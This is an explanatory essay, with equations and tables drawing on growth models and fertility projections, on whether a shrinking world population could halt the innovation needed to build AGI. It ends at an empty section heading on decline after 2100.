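# Could population decline halt innovation before AGI is built?

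## The argument that population decline could stop AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, including research. A few economists have asked whether it might fail to arrive in time, or at all, because the human population may start to shrink. Most people now live in countries where women have too few children to keep the population from shrinking in the long run. In the standard theory of economic growth, better technology comes from ideas, and ideas come from people. A population that kept shrinking would therefore produce fewer and fewer new ideas, and if they became too scarce early enough, nobody would find the ones still needed to build AGI.

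Laid out in steps, the argument is a chain of five links:

1. World fertility stays below the level at which people replace themselves.
2. The world's population therefore peaks and then shrinks.
3. Research effort shrinks with it.
4. New ideas dry up.
5. This happens before anyone builds AGI, and it lasts.

All five links have to hold. If each has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is about 33 percent.

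Much of this argument has nothing to do with AI, and many people accept a good part of it without drawing any conclusion about AGI. Charles Kenny of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, argues in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* (2023) that the world is running short of potential innovators and that productivity growth is already falling as a result. An essay from the Niskanen Center, another think tank, identifies the same two forces, declining returns to each hour of research and the end of population growth, as the most likely firm limit on technology. Only the last step of the argument concerns AGI, and it requires a much stronger claim.

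### Births, people and ideas

Demographers usually measure births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at the birth rates of a given year. Women may actually have more or fewer children than this, and in the long run what matters is completed fertility, the number they have had by age 50. But as the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde points out in an interview with Derek Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, completed fertility is known decades too late to be useful in a forecast.

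Replacement fertility is the rate at which a population holds steady in the long run. It is about 2.1 children per woman in rich countries and higher where mortality is higher, because more girls die before they can become mothers. At a rate of 1.4, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before, so after four generations its size has fallen to a fifth of the original. According to Fernández-Villaverde, a population keeps growing for 15 to 30 years after its fertility falls below replacement, because the large generations born earlier are still having children.

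In *The End of Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022) cites fertility rates from the United Nations' 2019 data. Italy and Spain had the lowest rates among his examples, at 1.3 children per woman. Japan's rate was 1.4, China's and the average across rich countries were both 1.7, and the American rate was 1.8. *Baby Bust* (Gilson, 2022), an article based on an interview with Jones, gives a world rate of 2.3, down from 5 in the 1950s. Jones points out that the difference between slightly more than two children and slightly fewer is nothing special to a family, but it determines whether the population grows or shrinks without limit.

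In growth theory, a smaller population could be poorer and less inventive, even with more land and copper for each person. The reason is that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. If one person eats an apple, nobody else can. GovAI's seminar transcript *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run* gives the contrasting example of the fundamental theorem of calculus, which a billion people can use at once without it running out. Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize for working out how nonrivalry affects an economy.

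If a farming district doubles its people, land and ploughs, it grows twice the food, and each person eats as well as before. But if someone in the district also discovers a better crop rotation, every farm can use it, so everyone eats better. Income per person therefore rises with the total stock of ideas, however many people share it. When more people look for ideas, they find more of them, and each one benefits everybody.

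Growth theorists usually add that ideas get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. The blog Cold Takes, in a summary of Jones's work, concludes that the world needs more and more researchers to keep innovating at the same rate. Theories with this feature are called semi-endogenous growth theories. For two centuries, population growth helped supply the extra researchers. If the population shrinks, fewer people will be available to look for new ideas as those ideas get harder to find.

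Because ideas cross borders, the relevant population is that of all the countries producing ideas, which may eventually be the whole world. Immigration can keep one country's population from shrinking but doesn't add to the world's total, although it may move people to places where they are more likely to do research.

### Slower growth, a ceiling, and never

Discussions of population and innovation often conflate three possible outcomes: slower growth, a ceiling on technology, and AGI never being built. Evidence for slower growth is not evidence for a ceiling, and a ceiling would not necessarily rule out AGI.

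Growth slows if there are fewer researchers or if each one finds less. Ideas still accumulate, but more slowly, so AGI comes later than it would have. Jones distinguishes a small population from a shrinking one. In his model, a population of constant size, however small, keeps adding ideas, and living standards rise without bound, though ever more slowly.

In what Jones calls the Empty Planet result, knowledge and living standards approach a ceiling as the population steadily shrinks. Suppose, for example, that each generation finds half as many ideas as the last. All future generations together will then find no more ideas than the present one does, however long they go on. A reader of the economist Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* objected to his claim that innovation would stop, arguing that it would only slow down in a smaller world. There would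 always be some new ideas while there were people, but their total would still be finite if the rate of discovery fell fast enough.

Even so, AGI might lie below the ceiling. Nobody knows how many more ideas it requires. If a shrinking humanity can still find that many, AGI arrives and the ceiling no longer matters, because machines can then take over the search. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford and a discussant at the seminar, said that the height of the ceiling can depend on modest changes in research funding or fertility, and that perhaps all that matters is getting past "the AI threshold".

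For AGI never to arrive, the ceiling on innovation must be too low to reach AGI and must stay there. Population decline may only delay AGI, because birth rates can recover. Hanson mostly describes a delay. In Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause*, he expects innovation to halt until well after fertility rises again, "plausibly many centuries later". He is bleaker in his other post, where he warns that solutions not found before the decline will probably never be found. Extinction would prevent AGI permanently. Managerial Econ's *Declining fertility rates* (2023) quotes Hanson's calculation that a world fertility rate of 1.4 would drive a population of ten billion to extinction in 1,660 years, though he thinks this unlikely.

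In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill considers how long a technological standstill could last. The forecaster Eli Lifland disputes his answer in a review, *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022). MacAskill grants that only one country has to restart progress, only once, and that given enough societies and enough time, one probably would. He argues that population decline makes this less reassuring, because an unusual culture in a much smaller world has further to grow before it can restart technological progress. Even a 10 percent chance that a standstill lasts ten thousand years makes its expected length over a thousand years. Lifland puts the expected length at 600 years and the chance of ten thousand or more below 2 percent, because as long as a few cultures keep their birth rates high, their descendants will come to make up most of humanity. They disagree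 more about whether growth will stagnate this century. MacAskill puts the chance at 35 percent and Lifland at 5 percent, largely because Lifland thinks transformative AI is much more likely to come first. Both men are estimating the length of a delay, and AGI would still be possible after even a ten-thousand-year standstill.

"Never" also has an exact meaning in a forecast. A forecaster gives each future year a probability that the event happens then, and if those probabilities add up to less than 100 percent, the remainder is the chance that it never happens. A forecaster who puts 10 percent on never can still name a median date for AGI, the year by which the chance that it has arrived reaches one half. But there is no average date, because in some cases AGI never arrives.

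The hazard is the chance per year that AGI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. Even a tiny hazard makes AGI certain to arrive eventually if it stays constant. At one in a thousand per year, the chance that the world is still without AGI falls to 37 percent after a thousand years and below 1 percent after five thousand. For there to be a substantial chance that AGI never arrives, the hazard must fall towards zero quickly. As an invented example, suppose it starts at 1 percent a year and halves every fifty years. The chance that AGI never arrives is then a little under one half. So a believer in the five-link chain has to claim that population decline would push the hazard down fast and that nothing would ever push it back up.

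Published forecasts rarely estimate this separately. Lifland reports that Samotsvety, a group of forecasters he belongs to, gave an 81 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100, "barring pre-TAI catastrophe". Transformative AI is a concept related to AGI but defined by the size of its effect on the world. The other 19 percent covers both the chance that it arrives after 2100 and the chance that it never arrives. A slow fall in births would hardly count as a catastrophe, so the population scenario is presumably part of that 19 percent, but the forecast doesn't show how large a part.

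### Where the argument came from

*Empty Planet* (2019), by Darrell Bricker, who runs the pollster Ipsos Public Affairs, and the journalist John Ibbitson, brought the demographic half of the argument to a wide public. The United Nations then expected the population to reach eleven billion this century before levelling off. In the preface, which the radio station WBUR reprinted in *The Road To 10 Billion* (2019), Bricker and Ibbitson side with demographers who expected a peak of around nine billion between 2040 and 2060. They write that the decline that follows "will never end", because of a "low-fertility trap" in which having one or two children becomes normal and stays normal. They add that no government has yet raised the fertility rate back to replacement, but a few decades of family policy are limited evidence that the decline will never end. Their economic worries are pensions, taxes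 and a shortage of young people to buy goods such as refrigerators. The preface mentions neither AI nor the supply of ideas.

Before reading the book, Jones had assumed, as most people did, that the population would settle at eight or ten billion. He then put negative population growth into the standard economic models, found that knowledge stopped growing, and named the result after the book. The paper circulated in 2020 and came out in the *American Economic Review* in November 2022. Jones writes that his results "are not a forecast". He was studying the effect of population decline alone, and he lists several things that could outweigh it. AI could produce enough ideas to keep growth going, medicine could reduce mortality to zero, or high-fertility groups could come to predominate. He told Gilson that by his calibration the slowdown is "not right around the corner".

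An online seminar on 7 October 2020 covered both AI and population decline. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, organised it with a group at the University of Virginia. Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University presented work with Charles Jones and Philippe Aghion on how AI could make growth explode if machines took over research completely. Charles Jones then presented his empty planet result. The announcement, OxTalks' *GovAI Webinar* (2020), wrongly described this result as "continuously declining living standards". In his model, living standards rise and then level off, and they would fall only if people also lost knowledge they already had.

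Rachael Ngai of the London School of Economics, the first discussant, connected the two papers. If AI can replace human researchers, the world escapes stagnation, but people have to build that AI first. The United Nations projected that population growth would stop in about 80 years, and Ngai asked whether that left enough time. She doubted that AI would arrive quickly. Large numbers of human researchers were still entering the field, and a machine built to recognise what people were doing in a video could identify Zumba dancing but got "drinking coffee" right less than 10 percent of the time, with very little improvement in a decade. Her example was fair in 2020 but is a poor guide to the systems of 2026. Her question still matters, because AI could relieve a shrinking world's shortage of ideas, but people need ideas to create it. Jones also asked, in his closing remarks, whether the AI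 revolution would come soon enough.

Few economists were thinking along these lines. Trammell told the seminar about a recent survey that asked economists and environmental scientists when growth would end. Of those with an opinion, about half said this century and half said never. The survey did not list low fertility as a possible reason, and apparently none of the respondents remarked on the omission.

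Hanson turned Ngai's question into a deadline for building human-level AI. He reached a similar result by tying innovation to the size of the world economy instead of the number of researchers, and cited Jones's model in support. *How Much More Innovation Before Pause*, from about 2023, argues that population will peak in perhaps thirty years, the economy will then shrink, and innovation will slow to a stop unless human-level AI is cheap enough by then to replace the missing people. He estimated that less than a century's worth of further innovation remained and thought it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI within it. He added that deliberately slowing AI down would make the deadline harder to meet. Much of his pessimism came from his long-held view that AI was far off. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, summarizes him as placing it at least a century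 away and perhaps several.

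## How growth models turn a shrinking population into stagnation

Growth models link population to technology through an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from the research effort and the ideas already found. Jones derived the Empty Planet result for two versions of this equation. In fully endogenous models, a given number of people raise knowledge by the same percentage every year, however much they already know. In semi-endogenous models, each further percentage gain takes more work than the last. Knowledge approaches a ceiling in both cases as the population shrinks, but the ceiling is much lower in semi-endogenous models.

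Jones uses a very simple economy, with no land or machinery. The stock of knowledge, A, has no natural unit, so he measures it by its effect on production: when A rises by 1 percent, so does output per person. Everyone works and occasionally has a new idea while working, so the research effort is simply the population, N. In Romer's model, by contrast, research has to pay, and it can stop altogether in a small population because the market for each invention is too small. Jones leaves that possibility out. He then lets the population shrink by a constant percentage each year:

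N = N₀ · exp(−ηt)

N₀ is today's population, t is time in years and η is the rate of decline. At η = 1 percent, the population halves every 69 years. A fertility rate of 1.4 with thirty years between generations gives a decline of about 1.35 percent a year.

### If ideas stay equally easy to find

In the fully endogenous model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people:

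g = αN

The constant α measures how good people are at finding ideas. With a constant population, g is constant too, and knowledge grows exponentially forever.

With a shrinking population, g falls in step with N. Suppose knowledge grows by 1 percent a year today and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year. After 69 years growth is down to 0.5 percent, and after 138 years to 0.25 percent. Adding up these growth rates over time gives the total rise in the logarithm of A:

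log A = log A₀ + (g/η) · (1 − exp(−ηt))

From here on, g means today's growth rate. As t increases, the exponential term vanishes, and knowledge approaches

A₀ · exp(g/η)

The fully endogenous ceiling is very sensitive to the rate of population decline. When g and η are both 1 percent, the ceiling is about 2.7 times today's level. If the population shrinks half as fast, the exponent doubles and the ceiling rises to 7.4 times today's level.

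### If ideas get harder to find

Jones helped to found semi-endogenous growth theory in the 1990s. Its idea production function has two more parameters:

growth rate of A = α · N^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many people find twice as many ideas. If it is 0.75, they find only about 68 percent more, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, then once knowledge has doubled, the same number of people can sustain only an eighth of its earlier growth rate.

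Steady growth in this model requires N^λ and A^β to grow at the same rate, so knowledge grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the population. With λ/β at about one third, 1 percent population growth supports knowledge growth of about a third of a percent. This rule fails when the population shrinks, because it would imply that knowledge shrinks too, while nothing in the equation removes knowledge and anyone still alive keeps adding a little. For a shrinking population, the equation has to be solved directly.

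To do that, write the growth rate as (dA/dt)/A and multiply both sides by A^β:

A^(β−1) · dA/dt = α · N^λ

The left-hand side is the rate at which A^β/β changes. So the amount that a year of research adds to A^β depends on how many people there are and not on how much they already know. Adding up the years from today gives

A^β = A₀^β + αβ ∫ N^λ dt

When N shrinks at rate η, N^λ shrinks at rate λη, and its total over all future time is N₀^λ/(λη). Today's growth rate is g = α · N₀^λ · A₀^(−β), and substituting it gives the ceiling:

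A₀ · (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

### Adding up all future research

People need not be the only source of research. Replacing N with effective research effort, E, which counts the work of people and machines together, gives the general form:

A^β = A₀^β + αβ ∫ E^λ dt

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same kind of equation with a general research input that AI could supply. Whatever the source of that input, knowledge has a ceiling exactly when the integral over all future time is finite. In the fully endogenous case (β = 0), log A replaces A^β and the condition is the same.

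With a constant population, the integral grows by the same amount every year, so knowledge grows without limit, but progress becomes very slow. If β is 3 and knowledge grows by 1 percent a year today, a constant population takes about 233 years to double its knowledge and 2,100 years to quadruple it.

Knowledge also has no ceiling if the population falls by 90 percent and then holds steady. If λ is 1, the smaller population adds to A^β a tenth as fast as before, and it can do so indefinitely. The same goes for a population that shrinks for three centuries and then recovers. Even if the population dwindles towards zero, knowledge can grow without limit as long as the decline slows down enough. For example, if the first halving takes a century, the next two centuries, the next four, and so on, the integral is still infinite when λ is 1 or below. The Empty Planet result therefore requires the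 decline to stay fast enough for the total of future research to be finite.

When that total is finite, it can be expressed as years of research at today's level. At η = 1 percent, it equals 100 years if λ = 1 and 133 years if λ = 0.75. So if λ = 1, a population that shrinks by 1 percent a year forever ends up where a constant population would be after a century. It does about 63 percent of its remaining research in the first hundred years.

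Better education could increase each person's research effort. Jones finds that this could make up for falling numbers only if the same 16 years of schooling produced exponentially rising skills, generation after generation. He knows of no evidence for that in data on individuals. If there is any limit to how skilled a person can become, better schooling raises the ceiling on knowledge but doesn't remove it.

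### How high the ceiling is, and how soon it comes

Jones takes his values for β and λ from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that β is about 3 if λ is 1, and about 2 if λ is 0.75. The table applies Jones's formulas to three rates of population decline, assuming knowledge initially grows by 1 percent a year. Each cell gives the ceiling as a multiple of today's knowledge, followed by the time needed to get halfway from today's level to the ceiling.

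| Population decline per year | Fully endogenous | Semi-endogenous, β = 3, λ = 1 | Semi-endogenous, β = 2, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.4 times, 252 years | 1.9 times, 86 years | 2.5 times, 133 years |
| 1% | 2.7 times, 97 years | 1.6 times, 49 years | 1.9 times, 73 years |
| 2% | 1.6 times, 41 years | 1.4 times, 28 years | 1.5 times, 40 years |

Jones gives the correct ceilings for a population decline of 1 percent a year but the wrong times for getting halfway to them. He says this takes 85 to 133 years in the semi-endogenous model and around 250 years in the fully endogenous one "for the parameter values just considered". Those times are for a decline of 0.5 percent. At 1 percent, the formulas in his appendix give 49 to 73 years and 97 years respectively, so stagnation would arrive considerably sooner than the main text implies.

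In the semi-endogenous model, the ceiling on knowledge is low, but it depends only weakly on how fast the population shrinks. If β is 3, doubling the rate of decline from 1 to 2 percent a year lowers the ceiling only from 1.6 to 1.4 times today's knowledge. The effect is small because the missing people's research would have taken a lot of effort for small gains.

For the same reason, population decline causes less of the slowdown than one might expect. With β at 3, growth in knowledge falls from 1 percent to 0.25 percent within a century if the population stays constant, and to 0.13 percent if it shrinks by 1 percent a year. Most of the fall in the first century happens because ideas get harder to find while the number of people looking for them has stopped growing. Population decline matters most in the very long run, when a constant population would still be making progress and a shrinking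 one would have almost stopped.

### Why waiting too long could matter

So far the rate of decline has been assumed. Jones also built a version in which parents choose how many children to have. Each person divides their time between working and raising children, and cares about their consumption and the number of their descendants. Parents don't consider the ideas their children might have, because those ideas benefit everybody and hardly change what any one family earns. As a result, families have fewer children than would be best for them all.

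Jones compares this outcome with what an imaginary planner would choose, who cares about the same things as the parents but does count the ideas. In his calibration, people live to 90 on average, λ is 0.75 and β is 2. Parents left to themselves spend an eighth of their time on children, including education, and the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year. A planner who takes over early enough eventually has people spend 46 percent of their time on children. The population then grows by 1.16 percent a year and income per person by 0.43 percent, indefinitely.

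A planner who takes over late, by contrast, eventually chooses the same shrinking population that parents choose. The planner values a child as much as its parents do, and also values the ideas the child will have. But as the population shrinks and knowledge accumulates, the flow of new ideas becomes tiny compared with the existing stock, and the value of a child's ideas falls towards zero. The planner is then left with no more reason to want children than the parents have. The decline also reinforces itself, because fewer people produce fewer new ideas.

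In Jones's model, a society that adopts the best policy while productivity growth is still 0.25 percent a year returns to lasting growth in both population and income. If it waits until productivity growth falls below about 0.1 percent, even the best policy leads to stagnation. The population may grow slowly for a while, but it later begins a permanent decline, and from then on income per person rises by only another 31 percent.

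Under the calibration's equations, an economy whose productivity grows by 1 percent today would take about 240 years to reach the threshold, and its population would have fallen by 70 percent by then.

The result also depends on what people value. In Jones's main calibration, extra consumption benefits people less as they get richer. When he makes that benefit fade faster, stagnation is the only long-run outcome, and acting early doesn't help. Lasting growth becomes possible again if he also makes ideas more important to the economy. He judges policies by the welfare of a family line, but notes that economists disagree about what "optimal" should mean when population size is itself a choice.

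More importantly for AGI, the trap depends on the planner's preferences, and nothing in the idea production function makes it inescapable. If people past the threshold had just enough children to keep the population constant, for whatever reason, knowledge would again grow without limit. The planner also values an idea only for the small percentage it adds to productivity. Someone who believed that a few more decades of research would produce AGI would value the next generation of researchers much more. So the trap is a reason to expect a shrinking society to keep shrinking, but it does not make population decline a permanent barrier to AGI.

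### If knowledge is lost

In the models so far, nobody ever forgets anything. Suppose instead that a constant fraction of knowledge, d, disappears every year:

growth rate of A = α · N^λ · A^(−β) − d

Even with a constant population, knowledge now has a ceiling. As A increases, discoveries add a shrinking percentage to it, while losses keep removing the same percentage. Growth stops when the two are equal. For example, if knowledge grows by 1 percent a year today after losses of 0.1 percent, and β is 3, a constant population can raise knowledge to only about 2.2 times today's level.

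With a shrinking population, knowledge eventually declines at a rate of d or λη/β, whichever is smaller. If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year and λ/β is one third, knowledge ends up falling by at most a third of a percent a year. At that maximum rate, it would halve in about two centuries. Jones calls declining knowledge "even more dire" than stagnation.

He doesn't think it especially likely, though. Historians know of fundamental ideas that disappeared when civilisations declined, but in his model people keep getting richer as their numbers fall, so they may well keep the means of storing what they know. He also cites the economist Michael Kremer, who described how Tasmania's technology declined over thousands of years and how the small population of nearby Flinders Island died out. Kremer thought such losses were probably of limited importance for the world as a whole. These small,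 isolated populations are weak evidence about a world that still has hundreds of millions of people and copies of its records in many places.

Some models include a loss of knowledge for a different reason. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) includes a 2 percent annual loss of knowledge to represent economic obsolescence, not ideas literally disappearing. Obsolescence matters for income because an outdated design no longer earns anything, but it is much less of a problem for building AGI, since researchers can still look up outdated methods.

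### Models in which incomes keep rising

Several economists have found that income per person can grow while the population shrinks, though some of these results apply to a transition rather than the long run. In *Demographic change and R&D-based economic growth*, Prettner and Trimborn argue that the usual link between slower population growth and slower economic growth depends on assuming that people live forever. When generations overlap instead, slower population growth can accompany faster economic growth for a substantial part of the transition.

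Sasaki and Hoshida (2016) pose a more direct challenge in *The Effects of Negative Population Growth*, where they put a shrinking population into a semi-endogenous growth model that includes physical capital. As Jones describes their result, income per person keeps growing because each worker has more and more machines and buildings, but technological progress falls to zero as people leave research. If they are right, a shrinking population could become steadily richer and still never find the ideas it needs for AGI.

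Jones also doubts that people would keep getting richer in this way. Sasaki and Hoshida assume that capital never wears out, so a fixed stock is shared among fewer and fewer people. But if machines and buildings wear out faster than the population shrinks, capital per person settles at a constant level and stops contributing to growth. Jones puts depreciation at 3 to 5 percent a year or more, well above his figure of 1 percent or less for population decline, so people would get only a one-time gain. In the standard growth model, if capital depreciates by 5 percent a year and earns a third of income, a population shrinking by 1 percent a year ends up about 12 percent richer per person than a constant one with the same technology.

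Christiaans (2011), in *Semi-endogenous growth when population is decreasing*, had already worked out what happens when capital wears out. In his model people learn by investing, so know-how depends on the capital stock and is lost when that stock shrinks. A mild population decline therefore makes income per person fall, whereas it only levels off in Jones's model. Income per person grows only if the population shrinks very fast, at a rate that is at least the depreciation rate and is higher the more people learn from investment. If depreciation is 5 percent and the learning effect is half as large as capital's ordinary contribution to output, the population has to shrink by more than 7.5 percent a year, which would halve it in about nine years, faster than any plausible fall in birth rates could.

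Daitoh (2020), in *Rates of Population Decline in Solow and Semi-Endogenous Growth Models*, addresses the complaint that models of this kind behave unusually only when the population declines unrealistically fast. He shows that much slower declines are sufficient if people learn enough from each other's knowledge. In Christiaans's model, however, people get poorer at rates of decline between the one at which the ordinary steady state disappears and the higher one at which income per person starts to grow. A stronger learning effect widens this range by lowering the first rate and raising the second.

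Natural resources seem a better candidate than machines, because land doesn't wear out. *Effects of Exhaustible Resources and Declining Population on Economic Growth* (Sasaki and Mino, 2021) found that when production uses up an exhaustible resource, income per person can grow in the long run whether the population grows or shrinks. Jones asks whether a single Robinson Crusoe with a whole planet of land and resources would really have an extremely high income. The answer depends on how well resources can substitute for people. Jones points to another model by Sasaki in which capital is a poor substitute for workers, so even unlimited capital per worker produces only limited output.

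How much people benefit from sharing resources among fewer people is partly an empirical question. In *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc (2023) compare this benefit with the loss from having fewer innovators, using a modified semi-endogenous model in which every population size has its own long-run level of productivity. Which effect is larger depends on whether the share of income that goes to natural resources exceeds a ratio of two parameters in the innovation process. They conclude that the loss of innovation outweighs the gain. The resource share of world income is small and has shown no trend in recent decades, even though the world's population doubled. In *Low Fertility and Population Decline*, Kuruc (2026) likewise describes the potential environmental benefits of a smaller population as small, and insignificant for living standards.

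The model of Le Van and colleagues, published in October 2026, shows how much can depend on this kind of assumption. It includes capital, research spending, researchers and the obsolescence described above. Whether income per person grows or declines depends on the percentage by which total output falls in the long run when the population falls by 1 percent. If that percentage is below 1, income per person rises. It is 0.95 in their baseline, so if the population shrank by 1 percent a year, income per person would grow by about 0.05 percent a year.

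That baseline assumes that doubling both workers and machines, with the same knowledge, less than doubles output, as if another input such as land were scarce. Le Van and colleagues also try the more usual assumption that output exactly doubles. The number then becomes 1.10, and income per person would fall by about 0.1 percent a year instead. Knowledge shrinks by 0.65 to 0.7 percent a year under both assumptions, so the small gain in income per person in the baseline comes entirely from having fewer people to share the output.

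## How far world population could fall, and for how long

Jones assumed a steady rate of population decline, η. We need demographic evidence to estimate how large that rate could be and how long it could last. In the countries that do most of the world's research, fertility is already well below replacement. Japan and Canada are among the countries with sustained rates below 1.5 births per woman, and China and South Korea are at or below one (Kearney and Levine 2025, *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*). The American rate is 1.6 (Rosin, *Should You Be Having More Babies*). India, at 2.0, has also dropped below replacement, and Europe as a whole is at about 1.5 (Spears, Vyas and colleagues 2024, *Long-term population projections*).

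### Is the world already below replacement?

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) conclude in *Terra Incognita* that world fertility is probably below replacement in 2026, for the first time in history. They put the replacement rate for the world, poor countries included, at about 2.2 children per woman. They put actual world fertility at no more than 2.19, according to a Spanish-language news report, Desde Abajo's *Estudio advierte que tasa de natalidad mundial cayó por debajo del nivel* (2026).

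A gap of 0.01 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the data. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists three other current estimates of world fertility: 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the United Nations and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau. It also cites a study of 194 countries in which civil registers captured only 77 percent of births. So nobody can be sure that world fertility has fallen below the replacement rate. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that fertility in the average country has been falling by about 0.062 births per woman a year. At that pace, it would fall from 2.29 to 2.19 in less than two years.

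Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's data cover 236 countries and territories from 1950 to 2023. Their single-factor model splits each country's fertility into a component that all countries share and a trend of its own. The shared component peaked in 1978. The countries' own trends now push fertility down; 219 of them are negative, and none is levelling off. These negative trends probably have a common cause that the shared component doesn't capture, since 219 countries are unlikely to have unrelated reasons for declining fertility. Having found that none of the usual explanations fits, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that the cause is "modernity itself", which in their view makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the blog post that publicised their abstract, suggests that birth control, spreading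 with a lag, could explain the shared component's decline since 1978.

Most surprisingly, fertility has fallen furthest in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women. Estimated fertility rates for 2025 are 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia, 1.35 in Iran and 1.52 in Brazil. Forecasters had expected such countries to keep the world average up. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris 2026) reports that births in recent data for 37 countries were 1.65 million, or 9.3 percent, below United Nations projections. Sub-Saharan Africa is the only major region with fertility still above two, and it is falling there too.

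Fertility can fall a long way without any dramatic change in how people live, because the smallest reduction a woman can make is one child. If half of all women had one fewer child, a fertility rate of 1.8 would fall to 1.3.

### Why the population is still growing

A population can keep growing after fertility falls below replacement. Suppose a village of 240 has 50 old people, 100 adults and 90 children, because fertility has just fallen 10 percent below replacement. A generation later, the old have died, the 100 adults are old, and the 90 children are adults with 81 children of their own. The village now has 271 people. Its population falls only in the following generation, to about 244.

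The village grew because its old people came from a small generation and a much larger one took their place. The same thing is happening worldwide. Most people who die of old age today were born when the world had three billion people or fewer, while births are still close to their all-time high, which the United Nations estimates was in 2014. In the long run, a population with a constant number of births each year settles at that number multiplied by life expectancy. If births stayed at their 2022 level of about 135 million a year and people lived for 73 years on average, the world would end up with about 9.9 billion people, well over a billion more than it has now.

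Population momentum can keep a population growing after fertility falls below replacement, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think it can sustain growth for about three more decades. Momentum also works in the other direction. A population that has been shrinking for a long time has many old people and few young adults, so it keeps shrinking for decades after fertility returns to replacement.

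Population is easy to forecast a few decades ahead because most of the people who will be having children then are already alive. Geruso and Spears note in *With a Whimper* that the United Nations' 1990 projection for 2025 was off by only 3.6 percent. The UN's longer-range forecasts have been less accurate. In 2004 it projected that the population would stabilise in the long run at about nine billion, and in 2014 demographers still thought a peak before 2100 unlikely. Both expectations have since changed because fertility fell faster than expected.

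### Projections to 2100

In the United Nations' 2024 projections, the world's population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and is about 10.2 billion in 2100. World fertility falls below replacement in about two decades and ends the century slightly above 1.8 births per woman.

In 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published a lower projection in *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*. It projected that the population would peak at about 9.7 billion in 2064 and fall to 8.8 billion by 2100. This projection is lower mainly because IHME expects fertility to fall to 1.66 births per woman. IHME bases its fertility forecast on women's schooling and access to contraception, both of which are still spreading.

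Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect an even earlier and lower peak, of about nine billion in 2056. At the other extreme, the US Census Bureau projects 10.9 billion people in 2100. Its fertility rate for that year, 1.81 births per woman, is close to the United Nations' figure, but its estimate of fertility today is higher, and the extra children will have had children of their own by 2100.

Much of the disagreement concerns countries where fertility is already very low. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares United Nations projections for 130 countries and territories with those of a neural network trained on past fertility rates. In 2023, 44 of these places had fertility below 1.5 births per woman. The United Nations expects nine of the 44 to be back at 1.5 or above by 2038. The neural network predicts that fertility in the 44 will rise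 slightly on average but stay below 1.5 in all of them. It also predicts that 14 more places will fall below that level, twice as many as the United Nations does.

These differences have only a modest effect on the supply of ideas over the next few decades. Population peaks at between nine and eleven billion in every case, so no mainstream projection has many fewer people alive in 2060 than today. The long-run fertility rate matters far more for what happens after 2100.

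### From fertility to a rate of decline

Even where hardly any children die, replacement is slightly above two, because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. Dividing a population's fertility by its replacement rate gives the size of each generation relative to the one before. To turn this into an annual rate, take the logarithm and spread it over the length of a generation:

η = ln(replacement fertility / actual fertility) / years per generation

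The table uses a replacement rate of 2.1 and 30 years per generation.

| Fertility rate | Size of each generation relative to the last | η, per year | Years for the population to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 0.51% | 135 |
| 1.68 | 80% | 0.74% | 93 |
| 1.48 | 70% | 1.17% | 59 |
| 1.2 | 57% | 1.87% | 37 |
| 1.05 | 50% | 2.31% | 30 |

A population reaches these long-run rates only after its momentum has run out. The rates agree well with more detailed calculations. When Spears and colleagues simulated a world with a fertility rate of 1.2, its population eventually halved every 40 years. Hanson's extinction estimate for a fertility rate of 1.4 implies a halving every 50 years, and the formula gives 51.

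When fertility is close to replacement, the time the population takes to halve depends heavily on the exact replacement rate. At a fertility rate of 1.68, the population halves in about 120 years if the replacement rate is 2.0, 93 years if it is 2.1 and 77 years if it is 2.2.

If world fertility stayed at the level the United Nations projects for 2100, η would be about 0.5 percent. At the level IHME projects, it would be about 0.8 percent. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think East Asia is likely to stay near one child per woman (η = 2.5 percent), Latin America around 1.2 (1.9 percent) and northern Europe perhaps near 1.5 (1.1 percent), while only very religious societies will sustain 1.8 (0.5 percent).

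If regions keep such different rates, the world's decline will slow, because the regions that shrink fastest will soon make up little of the total. Suppose two regions start with equal populations, and one shrinks by 2.5 percent a year and the other by 0.5 percent. Together they shrink by 1.5 percent a year at first, but after a century by only about 0.7 percent, because seven-eighths of the remaining people live in the slower-shrinking region. World population could therefore shrink at a constant η of 2 percent for centuries only if fertility were very low almost everywhere.

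### Decline after 2100

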